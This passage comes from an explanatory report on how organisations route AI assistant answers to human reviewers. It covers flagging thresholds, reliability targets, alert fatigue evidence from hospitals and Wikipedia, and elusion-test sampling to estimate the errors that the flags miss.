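Reviewers would have read none of the answers with a distorted scope, which apply a statement more widely than the source allows. For example, a travel policy might set a £180 limit for London, and the assistant might give it as the limit for the whole country. Such an error could be expensive, and this ranking would systematically let it through.

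The ranking also did worse when errors were weighted by their assumed impact, leaving 66.8% of the harm in unread answers, compared with 54.9% under the risk queue. The formula includes impact, but the most serious errors still ranked lower because their repairability was so low. An organisation mainly concerned about rare, serious mistakes might be better off with the simpler risk queue.

Several other limits make the result hard to apply directly. The errors were artificial, and no human reviewers took part. The researchers assigned repairability by type of error, and similar assumptions determined which corrections counted as successes. When they raised both parts of repairability by 0.2, the advantage disappeared, with a residual exposure of 0.888 against 0.881. The measure also gives no credit for withdrawing an answer, although a reviewer who can't work out the right scope can still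 protect the reader by stopping the answer from going out.

The review-value queue did keep its advantage when wrong answers were rarer. With 5% of answers wrong, close to the 3% in the company's example, it left a residual exposure of 0.551, compared with 0.632 for the risk queue.

The company can apply the idea by measuring how often its own reviewers catch each type of error, instead of using the assumed values. If they catch 95% of wrong numbers but only 50% of distorted scopes, the cost rule gives cut-offs of 3.2% and 6%. Answers with a suspected scope error then need a higher score to be sent for review, but reviewers still check the riskiest ones.

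### Starting from a reliability target

Some organisations can't put a price on an error but know what share of their results must be right. They can work backwards from that target to the amount of review it requires. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, do this for AI agents that audit patient records. One task is to decide whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gives a verdict and states its confidence, and cases below a confidence threshold go to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

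reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted cases + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

The study tested 16 systems on 750 cases, using half the cases to choose a threshold for each system and the other half to check it. A threshold passed only if the lower end of the margin of error on the second half reached the target.

Without human review, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. Reaching a target of 76% required human review of 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 29.6% with Sonnet 5, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 cases.

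The main reason is that Sonnet 5's stated confidence was better at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 68% compared with 60% for GPT-5.4. The reported figures imply that about 84% of the Sonnet 5 verdicts accepted without review were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. A company that compares models only on accuracy would miss this difference in staffing costs.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the general finding because many systems state only a few levels of confidence, so moving the threshold by one step can send hundreds of cases to review at once. Alibaba's Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was more informative. Yet 61.9% of Qwen's cases needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's, because the nearest threshold available for Qwen far exceeded the target. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used just five confidence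 levels and could meet the target only if people reviewed every case. Chatrath and colleagues recommend comparing systems across a range of targets.

The study also shows why a threshold needs testing on new data. GLM-5.2 seemed to need the least review, at 10.9%. Its estimated reliability was 76.2%, but it failed because the lower end of the margin was 72.5%. Across all targets and systems, only 46% of thresholds passed when the researchers aimed exactly at the target on the first half of the cases, compared with 95% when they aimed five points higher.

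All these results assume that 90% of reviewed cases end up right, but no clinician reviewed them for the study. The assumption also limits reliability in these tests to 90%, however many cases are reviewed. Sonnet 5 would still have passed if reviewers were right in only 68% of cases, while GPT-5.4 needed them to be right in 81%. Calculating this minimum is useful because an organisation then knows how accurate its reviewers must be before it relies on them.

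The company with 10,000 answers can make the same calculation. At the middle setting, 111 wrong answers a week reach readers, so 98.9% of its answers are right. A target of 99% allows only 100 wrong answers, so the system has to flag about 222 instead of 210. If the next 500 flags contain 35 errors, as in the hiring example, flagging the extra errors takes about 175 more reviews and brings the total to 87 hours. The company would need seven more hours a week, plus some spare reviewer time to keep the queue short.

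### Several thresholds on one score

Wikipedia lets its volunteers choose among several thresholds on the same score. A machine-learning service called ORES, trained on edits that people had already assessed, estimates how likely each new edit is to be damaging. The interface text from Wikimedia, the organisation that runs Wikipedia, describes these filters:

| Filter | What it finds |
|---|---|
| May have problems | Most flawed or damaging edits, with lower accuracy |
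| Likely have problems | Half of them, with medium accuracy |
| Very likely have problems | The most obvious 10%, with high accuracy |

According to Wikimedia's help text, stricter filters produce fewer false positives but miss more of the edits they are meant to find. A volunteer with ten minutes can use the strictest filter and spend nearly all that time on damaging edits, while someone with a free afternoon can use the loosest and look for subtler problems.

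The same score threshold doesn't suit every wiki, so Wikimedia sets the levels for its edit-review filters separately for each one. Wikimedia's *Change language describing "Likely" filters to avoid mentioning "May" filters* notes that three wikis had no "May have problems" filter at the time. A May 2024 copy of MediaWiki's *Help:New filters for edit review/Quality and Intent Filters* describes the ORES filters, which are available only on certain wikis. It also describes a newer model, enabled in 2024, that predicts how likely an edit is to need reverting and works in any language.

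A company can use several levels too, but it has to assign the reviews rather than let volunteers choose them. To keep most users from waiting, it might hold only the 217 answers above the strict threshold, which are the most likely to be wrong, until someone has read them. It could release the other 478 above the middle threshold immediately and review them the same day.

A badly chosen threshold soon makes its label meaningless. In November 2017, engineers changed the thresholds for labelling edits to Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database of facts. A user then complained that half the edits on their watchlist were labelled "very likely damaging", although they came from trusted users (Wikimedia, 2017). To guard against this, a company can test a new threshold on the previous week's answers before reviewers have to use it, counting the flags and reading a few dozen of the flagged answers.

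## What reviewers do with flags

The cost rule uses a fixed reviewer catch rate. In practice, that rate may fall as false alarms increase, because reviewers who keep finding nothing wrong have less reason to look closely. A looser threshold could then send reviewers more wrong answers without getting more of them corrected.

For the company with 10,000 answers a week, the middle setting flags 210 wrong answers and the loose one flags 270. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the flagged errors at the middle setting but only 70% at the loose one. They would catch 189 errors at either setting (0.9 × 210 or 0.7 × 270), but the loose setting would take 221 hours of review a week instead of 70 and cost an extra $9,090.

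A much smaller decline would make the loose setting the worse choice. Its advantage, $1,710 a week at a 90% catch rate, disappears once the rate falls below about 87%.

### How often clinicians override medication alerts

Much of the evidence on false alarms comes from hospitals, where prescribing software warns about allergies, overdoses and drug interactions. Clinicians override a warning by prescribing the drug anyway. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), a review of 17 papers, is the source of the often-cited figure that clinicians override 49% to 96% of warnings. A later review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, attributes the same range to a different study and applies it only to drug interaction warnings.

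The range leaves out some of the alerts that clinicians heeded most. Van der Sijs (2009), in *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, her doctoral thesis, reprints the review with its table of rates from nine papers. At one teaching hospital, the share of alerts that clinicians overrode depended on the type of alert and its severity:

| Type of alert | High severity | Low severity |
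|---|---:|---:|
| Overdose | 27% | 53% |
| Contraindication | 73% | 85% |
| Drug interaction | 85% | 93% |

Recent override rates can be even higher. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) examined all 101,492 drug-allergy alerts that prescribers at an Alabama hospital received in 2023. The prescribers overrode 98.9% of all the alerts and 98.5% of those about potentially life-threatening reactions.

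Overriding an alert can be the right decision. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* sampled 496 overrides by the 62 primary care providers who overrode interaction alerts most often, and judged 68% of the overrides appropriate. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode about 60% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in kidney patients. Their most common reason was that they planned to measure the blood pressure again, which is a sensible response to the alert.

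Approving a flagged answer unchanged is the text-review equivalent of an override. At the loose setting, reviewers who caught 90% of the errors would approve 89% of the flagged answers, and reviewers who caught 70% would approve 91%. Missed errors would triple, from 27 to 81, but a manager who watched only the approval rate would probably not notice.

The hospital percentages don't apply to reviewing text. A prescriber has already made a decision and is busy with a patient when the alert interrupts. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record for another purpose. Someone whose job is to review AI-written answers has no other task to return to and usually didn't write the answer, so outright dismissal should be less common.

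### What causes alert fatigue

Alert fatigue means that people respond less to alerts when they receive too many. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for it in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. One is overload, in which people lack the attention to separate useful alerts from the rest. The other is desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it.

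The researchers analysed 1.27 million reminders about care such as vaccinations, along with 326,000 drug alerts, all sent to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York over three and a half years. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. Each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient lowered acceptance by another 10%.

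Clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer reminders, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. The results support overload more than desensitisation. However, they come from comparing clinicians rather than from an experiment, and Ancker and colleagues cite other research that found no link between the number of alerts and the override rate.

This suggests that in text review, ten flags on one answer, or the same flag on ten similar answers, may do more harm than a long queue of varied cases. Nobody in the study was reviewing text, so a company should test whether this holds for its own reviewers.

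### Ignoring flags, approving by habit and trusting the machine

Reviewers can let a flagged error through in several ways, which need different remedies.

**Ignoring a flag** means never examining the answer. Alerts are ignored in a similar way in security operations centres, where analysts check software alerts for signs of cyberattacks. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* that analysts with too many false alerts write rules that suppress whole groups of them, or skim the queue by severity. At one large site, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

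Like text reviewers, the analysts work through a queue of machine-generated warnings. But only one alert in 10,000 is right, compared with three flags in ten at the company's middle setting, so analysts have more reason to stop looking. The evidence is also limited, because Ndichu and colleagues found that only a small part of the research they surveyed came from working security centres, and they draw partly on analysts' own accounts and industry reports.

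**Approving by habit** means approving an answer without checking it. The Alabama hospital's data fit this pattern. If a patient has taken a drug before without harm, that is a good reason to override an allergy alert. Yet prescribers overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when there was no record that the patient had. Physicians also told the researchers informally that they often expect a false alert and select a meaningless reason, such as the default option. Masud and colleagues can't tell how many overrides were habitual, but reviewers could easily complete a form with a default reason without thinking.

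This risk probably does carry over to text, since approving an answer takes one click and checking it takes minutes.

**Automation bias** occurs when a reviewer examines an answer but gives the system's assessment too much weight. The reviewer might change a correct answer because the system marked it as contradicted, or approve a wrong one because its score is low. Ndichu and colleagues list over-reliance on severity scores among analysts' habits, which is evidence that the problem occurs but doesn't show how often it causes wrong decisions. In text review, the risk is probably greatest when the source is long or technical, because accepting the system's assessment then saves the most work.

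The review log can help distinguish these problems. Unopened flags suggest that reviewers are ignoring them, and approvals within a few seconds suggest habit. Automation bias is harder to see because the reviewer may have spent plenty of time on the answer. To detect it, the company can include some flags it knows are wrong and count how often reviewers accept them.

### Why people miss rare errors

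False alarms also make real errors rarer among the answers a reviewer reads. In visual search experiments, people look for a target among similar objects and report whether it is there. Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

Later experiments have repeated the finding. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that miss rates have risen from 10% to between 30% and 40% when targets became rarer and nothing else changed. Radiologists, airport security officers and untrained people show a similar pattern. Misses rise mainly because people require more evidence before they report a target, so false alarms usually fall. People may also stop searching sooner.

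Lapses of attention may contribute too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

The share of flagged answers that contain errors, which is the precision of the flags, is 30% at the middle setting and 12% at the loose one. The 12% is close to the 10% in many of the experiments, so the assumed fall in the catch rate from 90% to 70%, which raises misses from 10% to 30%, is plausible. But the experiments usually compare rare targets with ones that appear about half the time, so a drop from 30% to 12% may have a smaller effect.

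Reviewing text also differs from searching a picture. People in these experiments often decide within seconds, while a review in the company's example takes six minutes. A contradiction flag shows reviewers which claim to examine, so they mostly have to judge whether two statements conflict.

In judgement tasks, rarity can have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories one at a time. When one category became rare and people received no feedback, they began to include items in it that they would have left out before. With feedback, they became stricter. Reviewers who rarely learn whether they were right might start treating harmless rounding as an error.

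The search experiments apply most directly when a reviewer has to read a whole answer without knowing what might be wrong. This is common in mandatory review, where a pharmacist may read 50 correct answers for each wrong one.

### A calm day or a badly tuned alarm

A reviewer who finds no errors all morning can't easily tell whether the answers are good or the detector is faulty. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem at Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University. Its reviewers look for outbreaks and reporting errors in up to five million data points a day, such as case and death counts.

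Delphi first tried fixed rules, which produced tens of thousands of alerts a day. When the alerts were uninteresting, reviewers couldn't tell whether it was a calm day or the thresholds needed resetting. They stopped using the alerts and inspected charts by hand, guided partly by the news. They missed important events, particularly in smaller regions.

The replacement system scores each data point by how far it is from its expected value, then ranks the data for review. Reviewers begin at the top and stop when the next items no longer seem worth their time. They can also see data from neighbouring regions, filter out unmaintained sources, and use a map to decide where to look.

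In a three-month test, reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast as they had by hand, and recorded up to 49 in a session instead of one or two. They were also about five times as fast as with an earlier version that had the ranking but few of the other tools, so the added context and filters probably contributed much of the gain.

The 54-fold figure is a comparison with manual inspection, not with a working alert system. The project had only three reviewers, and the increase in recorded events doesn't show how many they missed. The more useful finding for text review is that people may abandon a long list of alerts that all look the same.

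A ranked queue helps a reviewer decide when to stop, but the detector behind it can still be faulty. The company can also tell reviewers how many errors to expect. If flags are independent, the chance of 20 false alarms in a row is less than one in 1,000 at the middle setting and about one in 13 at the loose one. Such a run is therefore a reason to check the detector at the middle setting but fairly ordinary at the loose one.

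The fault in a flagging rule may be simple. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert meant for staff admitting patients that also fired when outpatient staff opened a record. Reviewers should be able to report a faulty rule as well as dismiss its individual flags.

### What a flag should show

A flag should give the reviewer enough evidence to reach a decision without repeating the search. For the £150 hotel answer, it might look like this:

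| Item | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Claim | Staff can claim up to £150 for a hotel night in London. |
| Opposing passage | "The maximum for a hotel night in London is £180." |
| Document behind the answer | Staff wiki travel guide, last revised May 2023; replaced |
| Authoritative document | Travel policy, in force since April 2026 |
| Reason for the flag | Possible contradiction: the figures differ, and the policy has replaced the guide. |

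Each passage should link to its full page. "Possible contradiction" is better than "error" because the detector or the policy could be wrong.

Van der Sijs recommends alert text that clinicians can understand at a glance, with a justification and easy access to more detail. An alert at her hospital in Rotterdam warned prescribers about drugs that patients should take several hours apart, but prescribers had to scroll to read the full advice. Of the alerts the researchers could assess, 17% appeared when prescribers had already entered suitable times.

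More information doesn't always improve decisions. In another study in the thesis, showing physicians how serious each alert was left them better informed, but they overrode alerts more often. In Chen and colleagues' tests, models acting as reviewers rejected more correct work when given detailed accounts of an AI system's checks, though people may react differently. The Wikipedia editors found more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE, but they used the whole tool, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of displaying evidence.

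It is also unclear whether a flag should suggest a correction. Van der Sijs describes a similar dispute about prescribing software. Supporters argue that an alert changes more decisions if it proposes an alternative, while critics worry that clinicians will stop relying on their own judgement. In text review, a suggested correction such as "£180" would save typing but could encourage automation bias. The system could hide the suggestion until the reviewer has recorded whether the claim is wrong.

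The company can test these choices on its own reviewers. It could show half of them the opposing passage with key words highlighted and the other half the same passage without highlights. Some of the highlighted words should be irrelevant or come from an outdated document. If highlighting helps reviewers catch more wrong answers but also leads them to change more correct ones, the company can weigh the two effects.

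### Five decisions, including retiring the source

A form that offers only "approve" and "reject" loses information that could prevent the next error. Reviewers need at least these options:

| Decision | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | The answer is right, and the flag was a false alarm. | Staff could carry over ten days of leave at the end of 2025, when the old policy applied. |
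| Correct | The answer is wrong, and the evidence gives the right one. | The reviewer changes £150 to £180. |
| Withdraw | The answer is wrong or unsupported, and the reviewer can't establish the right one. | The assistant gives a medicine dose without a source. |
| Retire the source | The document no longer applies. | The old wiki guide gets an end date and a link to the travel policy. |
| Escalate | The decision needs authority or knowledge that the reviewer lacks. | HR decides how much leave night staff can carry over. |

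A reviewer may need to take more than one action. Correcting the hotel answer helps one employee, and retiring the wiki guide stops the assistant from giving the same wrong figure to the next. If only the guide's owner can retire it, the reviewer sends the owner a request, and the search step leaves the guide out until the owner replies.

Suppose the guide causes 15 flags a week, each taking six minutes to review. Reviewers would spend 78 hours a year on them, while finding the guide's owner and updating the register might take one hour. Retiring the guide also prevents errors that the detector or the reviewers would have missed. Switching off the flag would save the same 78 hours but leave the wrong answers in circulation.

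A single unresolved allergy record can cause many repeated alerts. The 101,492 allergy alerts concerned only 9,111 patients, an average of 11 each. In 52% of the alerts, the patient had already received the same drug after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues estimate that using records of earlier doses could safely remove 52% to 70% of the alerts, although they assume that patients who had received a drug had tolerated it.

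Reviewers shouldn't be able to retire a document just because they are tired of its flags. Van der Sijs asked 24 doctors and pharmacists which of 24 frequently overridden alerts their hospital could safely turn off, and they were not unanimous about any of them. The more often clinicians overrode an alert, the more respondents wanted to turn it off, but their recommendations were unrelated to the alert's official seriousness rating. A request to retire a document should therefore name its replacement or include the owner's confirmation that it no longer applies.

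### How well the remedies work

Tiers put the strongest warnings first. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, generated alerts about unusual treatment decisions for heart surgery patients and asked 15 experts to assess 222 of them. The share worth raising ranged from 25% to 66%, depending on the type of decision and how unusual it was, and was highest among the strongest outliers. A score can therefore concentrate useful alerts at the top, but the study didn't test whether people pay more attention to a top tier. The override rates in van der Sijs's table give mixed evidence on that. Clinicians at the hospital described earlier heeded severe alerts more, but those in another study overrode 89% of the most serious interaction alerts and 85% of the least serious.

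Ancker and colleagues' finding on repeated reminders indirectly supports grouping flags by source. The reviewer would open one case that lists all 15 answers based on the wiki guide, decide whether the guide still applies, and check each claim that depends on it. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* suggests letting clinicians postpone a repeat alert for a year. A reviewer's decision on a flagged answer, however, should last only until the document, the rule or the answer changes.

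The evidence for limits per shift is weaker. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study in UK hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift rated themselves less vigilant than those who received fewer than ten. Workload itself had no measurable effect on the New York clinicians. Neither study shows how many six-minute reviews a person can do well. A company can find its own limit by comparing catch rates early and late in a shift. If reviewers can't get through all the flags within that limit, the company should raise the threshold.

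Planted test cases have better experimental support. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to find a letter T among similar shapes. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials that all contained a T and told students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

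In a second experiment, people searched for the letters T and O, and they improved more at finding the letter that researchers had planted more often in the extra trials. If a company plants only wrong numbers, reviewers may get better at spotting them but still miss a rule that the assistant has applied too widely. Test cases should therefore copy the range of errors that reviewers have confirmed in real answers.

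Planting cases at the same rate as the experiment, one for every five real ones, would add 139 reviews a week at the middle setting and take 14 hours, more than the reviewers have to spare. Planting fewer can still measure the catch rate, even if it doesn't improve attention. Of 50 planted errors, reviewers would find about 45 at a 90% catch rate and 35 at 70%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Airports already use planted cases this way by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and retraining screeners whose results fall below a standard. The company would need to label its planted answers in the system so that none reaches a user.

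Research on second readers is inconclusive. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which using two searchers reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including paired searchers and forced slower responses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but they also increased false alarms.

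At the middle setting, with a 90% catch rate, reviewers approve 506 flagged answers a week, of which 21 are wrong. Having a second reader check all 506 would take 51 hours and cost $3,036. A second reader who caught 90% of the 21 errors would prevent $3,780 of losses, but one who caught 70% would prevent only $2,940. Only 4% of these answers are wrong, and rare errors are harder to find. A second reading is easier to justify for medicine doses and other mandatory subjects, where one missed error can cost far more than $200.

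## Measuring what the flags miss and adjusting them

The review log records what reviewers decided about flagged answers, but not which unflagged answers were wrong. Suppose the company's log for a week at the middle setting shows 695 flags, 210 of them on wrong answers, for a precision of 30%. The other 9,305 answers went out without review. The log would be the same whether none of those were wrong (100% recall) or 900 were (19% recall).

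To find out what the flags miss, someone has to read a sample of the unflagged answers, because more analysis of the log isn't enough. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that checking only the selected items, however many there are, can't put any useful limit on what the selection missed.

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors tend to give the definitive test to patients whose first test was positive, which distorts estimates of the first test's accuracy (*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, 2025). *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) connects this bias to a similar problem in machine learning, where an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes.

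High precision can hide low recall. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 study in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average, 79% of what they found was relevant, but they had found only 20% of the relevant documents.

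### The elusion test

Lawyers have an established way to estimate what a search missed, called an elusion test. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over relevant documents from a collection too large to read, so it uses keywords or software to select the likely ones. For the test, people read a random sample of the documents left behind, known as the null set. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant.

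One such test took place in a patent dispute over a neck cooling fan. According to FindLaw's copy of the decision, Deal Genius, one of the parties, sampled 2,397 documents from a null set of 590,706 and found two more relevant ones. That suggests the whole null set contained about 490 relevant documents, although a sample with only two hits is consistent with anything from about 60 to 1,780.

The company can test its unflagged answers in the same way:

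missed errors = unflagged answers × share of the sample that is wrong

recall = wrong answers flagged ÷ (wrong answers flagged + missed errors)

Suppose reviewers read 300 randomly chosen unflagged answers and find three errors, a rate of 1%. At that rate, the 9,305 unflagged answers contain about 93 errors. The flags caught 210 errors, so their estimated recall is 210 ÷ 303, or 69%.

Three errors are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from roughly 0.2% to 2.9%, which corresponds to 19 to 269 missed errors. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 44% to 92%.

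The company should calculate the interval with an exact binomial method, which many free online calculators offer. The common normal approximation gives −0.1% to 2.1% here, but an error rate can't be negative. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) compares several methods for recall, and Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari cite its finding that the normal approximation performs poorly.

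The system may have missed errors even if a sample of unflagged answers contains none. If 90 of the 9,305 unflagged answers are wrong, about 1 in 19 samples of 300 answers will contain no errors. Lonkar gives a quick upper limit for such cases. If all *n* sampled answers are correct, the error rate is at most about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. For 300 answers that is 1%, or up to 93 missed errors.

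Hospital data show how much such estimates can vary. In *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026) tested a program that searches patient records for recurrent breast cancer. The team had read every patient's record, so they knew that the program found 63% of recurrences within three years (its recall). They then estimated recall using only the records that the program had flagged and a random 125 of the others. Over 500 repetitions, 95% of the estimates fell between 45% and 87%.

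### Narrowing the range

A larger sample narrows the range, but slowly. If 1% of the sampled answers are wrong each time, the results are:

| Unflagged answers read | Errors found | Missed errors a week | Recall | Reviewer hours |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 3 | 19 to 269 | 44% to 92% | 30 |
| 1,200 | 12 | 48 to 162 | 56% to 81% | 120 |
| 2,400 | 24 | 60 to 138 | 60% to 78% | 240 |

Quadrupling the sample roughly halves the width of the range. The company's reviewers have only about ten spare hours a week, which is too little time to read even 300 answers. They could read 75 a week in 7.5 hours and pool the results, reaching 300 after four weeks and 1,200 after 16. No user is waiting for these checks, so reviewers can do them when the queue is short. Pooling works only while the model, the documents and the flagging rules stay much the same.

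Lawyers often use a sample of about 2,400 because it gives a margin of error of two percentage points. Grossman and Cormack warn that people misread this margin. 2% of 9,305 answers is 186, twice the number of missed errors the company is trying to estimate. The margin assumes the worst case, a rate near 50%, so the range in the table is narrower, but it is still much wider than two percentage points of recall.

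The company can also sample more heavily where errors are likelier. In its example, the 1,515 answers between the middle and loose thresholds contain 60 of the 90 missed errors, and the other 7,790 contain 30. Reviewers could read 114 from the first group and 186 from the second, and then weight each error by the number of answers it represents:

| Unflagged answers | Total | Read | Errors found | Weight | Estimated errors |
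|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Just below the threshold | 1,515 | 114 | 5 | 13.3 | 66 |
| All others | 7,790 | 186 | 1 | 41.9 | 42 |

The estimate is 108 missed errors, or 66% recall. Without the weights, six errors in 300 would suggest 186 missed errors and 53% recall.

This split reduces the typical error in the estimate by about 15%, compared with 300 answers chosen at random. Concentrating further would make the estimate worse. With 250 answers from just below the threshold and only 50 from the rest, the typical error would be about a third larger than with a random sample, because each error found in the second group would count as 156 errors. The gains in Tang and colleagues' tests were smaller. Sampling by risk narrowed the ranges by about 4% in simulations where the risk score was most informative, and it brought no consistent gain on the cancer records. A random sample is therefore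 a sensible way to start.

Weights matter even more when the company combines the sample with the flagged answers. If it counted all 995 reviewed answers equally, it would find 213 errors, 210 of them flagged, and report a recall of 99%. Tang and colleagues found that this mistake overstated recall by an average of 13 percentage points across 162 simulated scenarios.

### Errors that reviewers miss

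The 69% estimate is the recall of the flags alone. If reviewers catch 90% of the 210 wrong answers sent to them, they correct 189 and approve 21. Grossman and Cormack use the term end-to-end recall for recall across both steps. Here it is 62%, because 189 of an estimated 303 wrong answers are both flagged and corrected.

The log can't show this loss either, because it records the 21 as correct. Reviewers need to recheck a sample of the approved flags as well as the unflagged answers.

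ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives a hypothetical legal case in which the loss is much larger. Reviewers had marked 250,000 documents relevant, and a sample of the four million unread ones suggested that 80,000 more were relevant, for a recall of 76%. But samples of the documents they had read showed that 10% of those marked relevant were not, and that 40% of the 750,000 marked irrelevant were relevant. With these mistakes included, recall was 37%. The article's author works for an e-discovery company and has advised plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests. Still, the arithmetic is sound, and courts hearing claims against Uber and over insulin prices have refused to accept a sample of only the unread documents.

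The people who check the sample can disagree too. Grossman and Cormack report that when two competent teams read the same documents, each typically marks no more than about 70% of those the other considers relevant. Recall therefore depends partly on whose judgement is used to measure it. In a 2026 comparison by the law firm Redgrave, an AI tool had 88% recall and an older system with human reviewers had 64%, as judged by an expert. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) found that the difference essentially disappears if the same reviewers have the final say on both tools' selections, or if nobody filters either tool's selections.

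Reviewers will probably agree more often about a hotel limit than about relevance, but they may still differ on whether an incomplete answer counts as wrong, so the company should define an error in writing before sampling. It should also mix flagged and unflagged answers in one batch and hide which is which, so that reviewers don't expect the unflagged ones to be correct.

### Switching off one signal

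The company can measure what a signal contributes by recalculating the scores of stored answers without that signal. This requires a record of every signal for each answer, including unflagged answers, and doesn't affect live users.

Suppose that switching off the dormancy signal removes 120 of the week's 695 flags, six of them on wrong answers. The company would save 12 hours of review, worth $720. It would also stop catching those six errors, and catching them is worth $180 each on average, or $1,080 in total. Keeping the signal is therefore worth a net $360 a week. But with only six errors in the count, the true weekly average could be anywhere from about two to 13, and the signal breaks even at four. The company should combine counts from several weeks before deciding.

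The answer can change when reviewer hours are limited, because the 12 hours could go to the 120 answers next in the ranking. If 7% of those are wrong, as in the earlier hiring example, reviewers would see about eight errors instead of six. The company should then give dormancy fewer points, even though reviewing its flags is worth the time. Nobody has reviewed those next 120 answers, so the 7% estimate has to come from the random sample.

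Overlapping signals need to be tested together. If replaced documents trigger both the dormancy signal and the contradiction check, switching off either one may let through almost no extra errors because the other still flags the answers, but switching off both could let through many.

The test doesn't apply to flags for mandatory subjects, which don't depend on the error rate.

### Seeded errors

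Real errors are scarce, so testing a detector on them takes time. The company can instead insert known errors into copies of correct answers and count how many the detector flags. These seeded errors are separate from the planted cases that keep reviewers alert. If the detector flags 70 of 100, the 95% confidence interval for its recall on such errors is 60% to 79%. Estimating recall that precisely from unflagged answers took a sample of about 2,400.

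Seeded errors are often easier to detect than real ones. Changing £180 to £108, for example, creates a clear contradiction with a current policy. When the flags miss a real error, it is often because the register lacks the right document, the wording is vague, or the checker misreads the source in the same way as the writing model. People tend to seed only the errors they have thought of, and a language model asked to invent errors may produce ones that other models easily recognise.

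Measured recall also depends on the mix of seeded errors. Suppose the detector catches 95% of wrong numbers and 50% of rules applied too widely. If 80% of the seeded errors are wrong numbers and the rest are rules applied too widely, measured recall is 86%. If only 40% of real errors are wrong numbers, recall on real errors is 68%. The company can correct for this by weighting the detector's recall for each error type by that type's share of confirmed errors, including those from the random sample.

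To test whether the system flags an outdated source, the company should put an old policy into a test copy of the document collection and have the assistant answer from it, because editing the finished answer would test only the contradiction check.

Seeded errors are most useful for comparisons over time. If the detector caught 90 of 100 last month and catches 70 of the same 100 after an update, something has probably broken. But if the company keeps adjusting the detector to catch those 100, the score will rise without any improvement on real errors. The company should therefore keep a second set of seeded errors that nobody uses for tuning.

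### A scorecard

Lonkar's framework for financial documents lists seven measures of human review. The paper proposes them without testing them and doesn't give formulas, so the calculations below are one reasonable interpretation:

| Measure | Calculation | Where the data come from |
|---|---|---|
| Review rate | Answers reviewed ÷ all answers | Review log |
| Review time | Average minutes per review | Review log |
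| Correction yield | Reviews that correct an error ÷ all reviews | Review log, with a sample rechecked |
| Errors wrongly accepted | Wrong answers approved ÷ wrong answers reviewed | Rechecked approvals or planted cases |
| Correct outputs wrongly changed | Correct answers changed ÷ correct answers reviewed | Rechecked changes |
| Reviewer agreement | Matching verdicts ÷ answers that two people read | Independent double reading |
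| Unresolved cases | Cases without a decision ÷ all reviews | Review log |

At the middle setting, the company's review rate is 7%, its correction yield is 27%, and its reviewers wrongly accept 10% of the errors they see.

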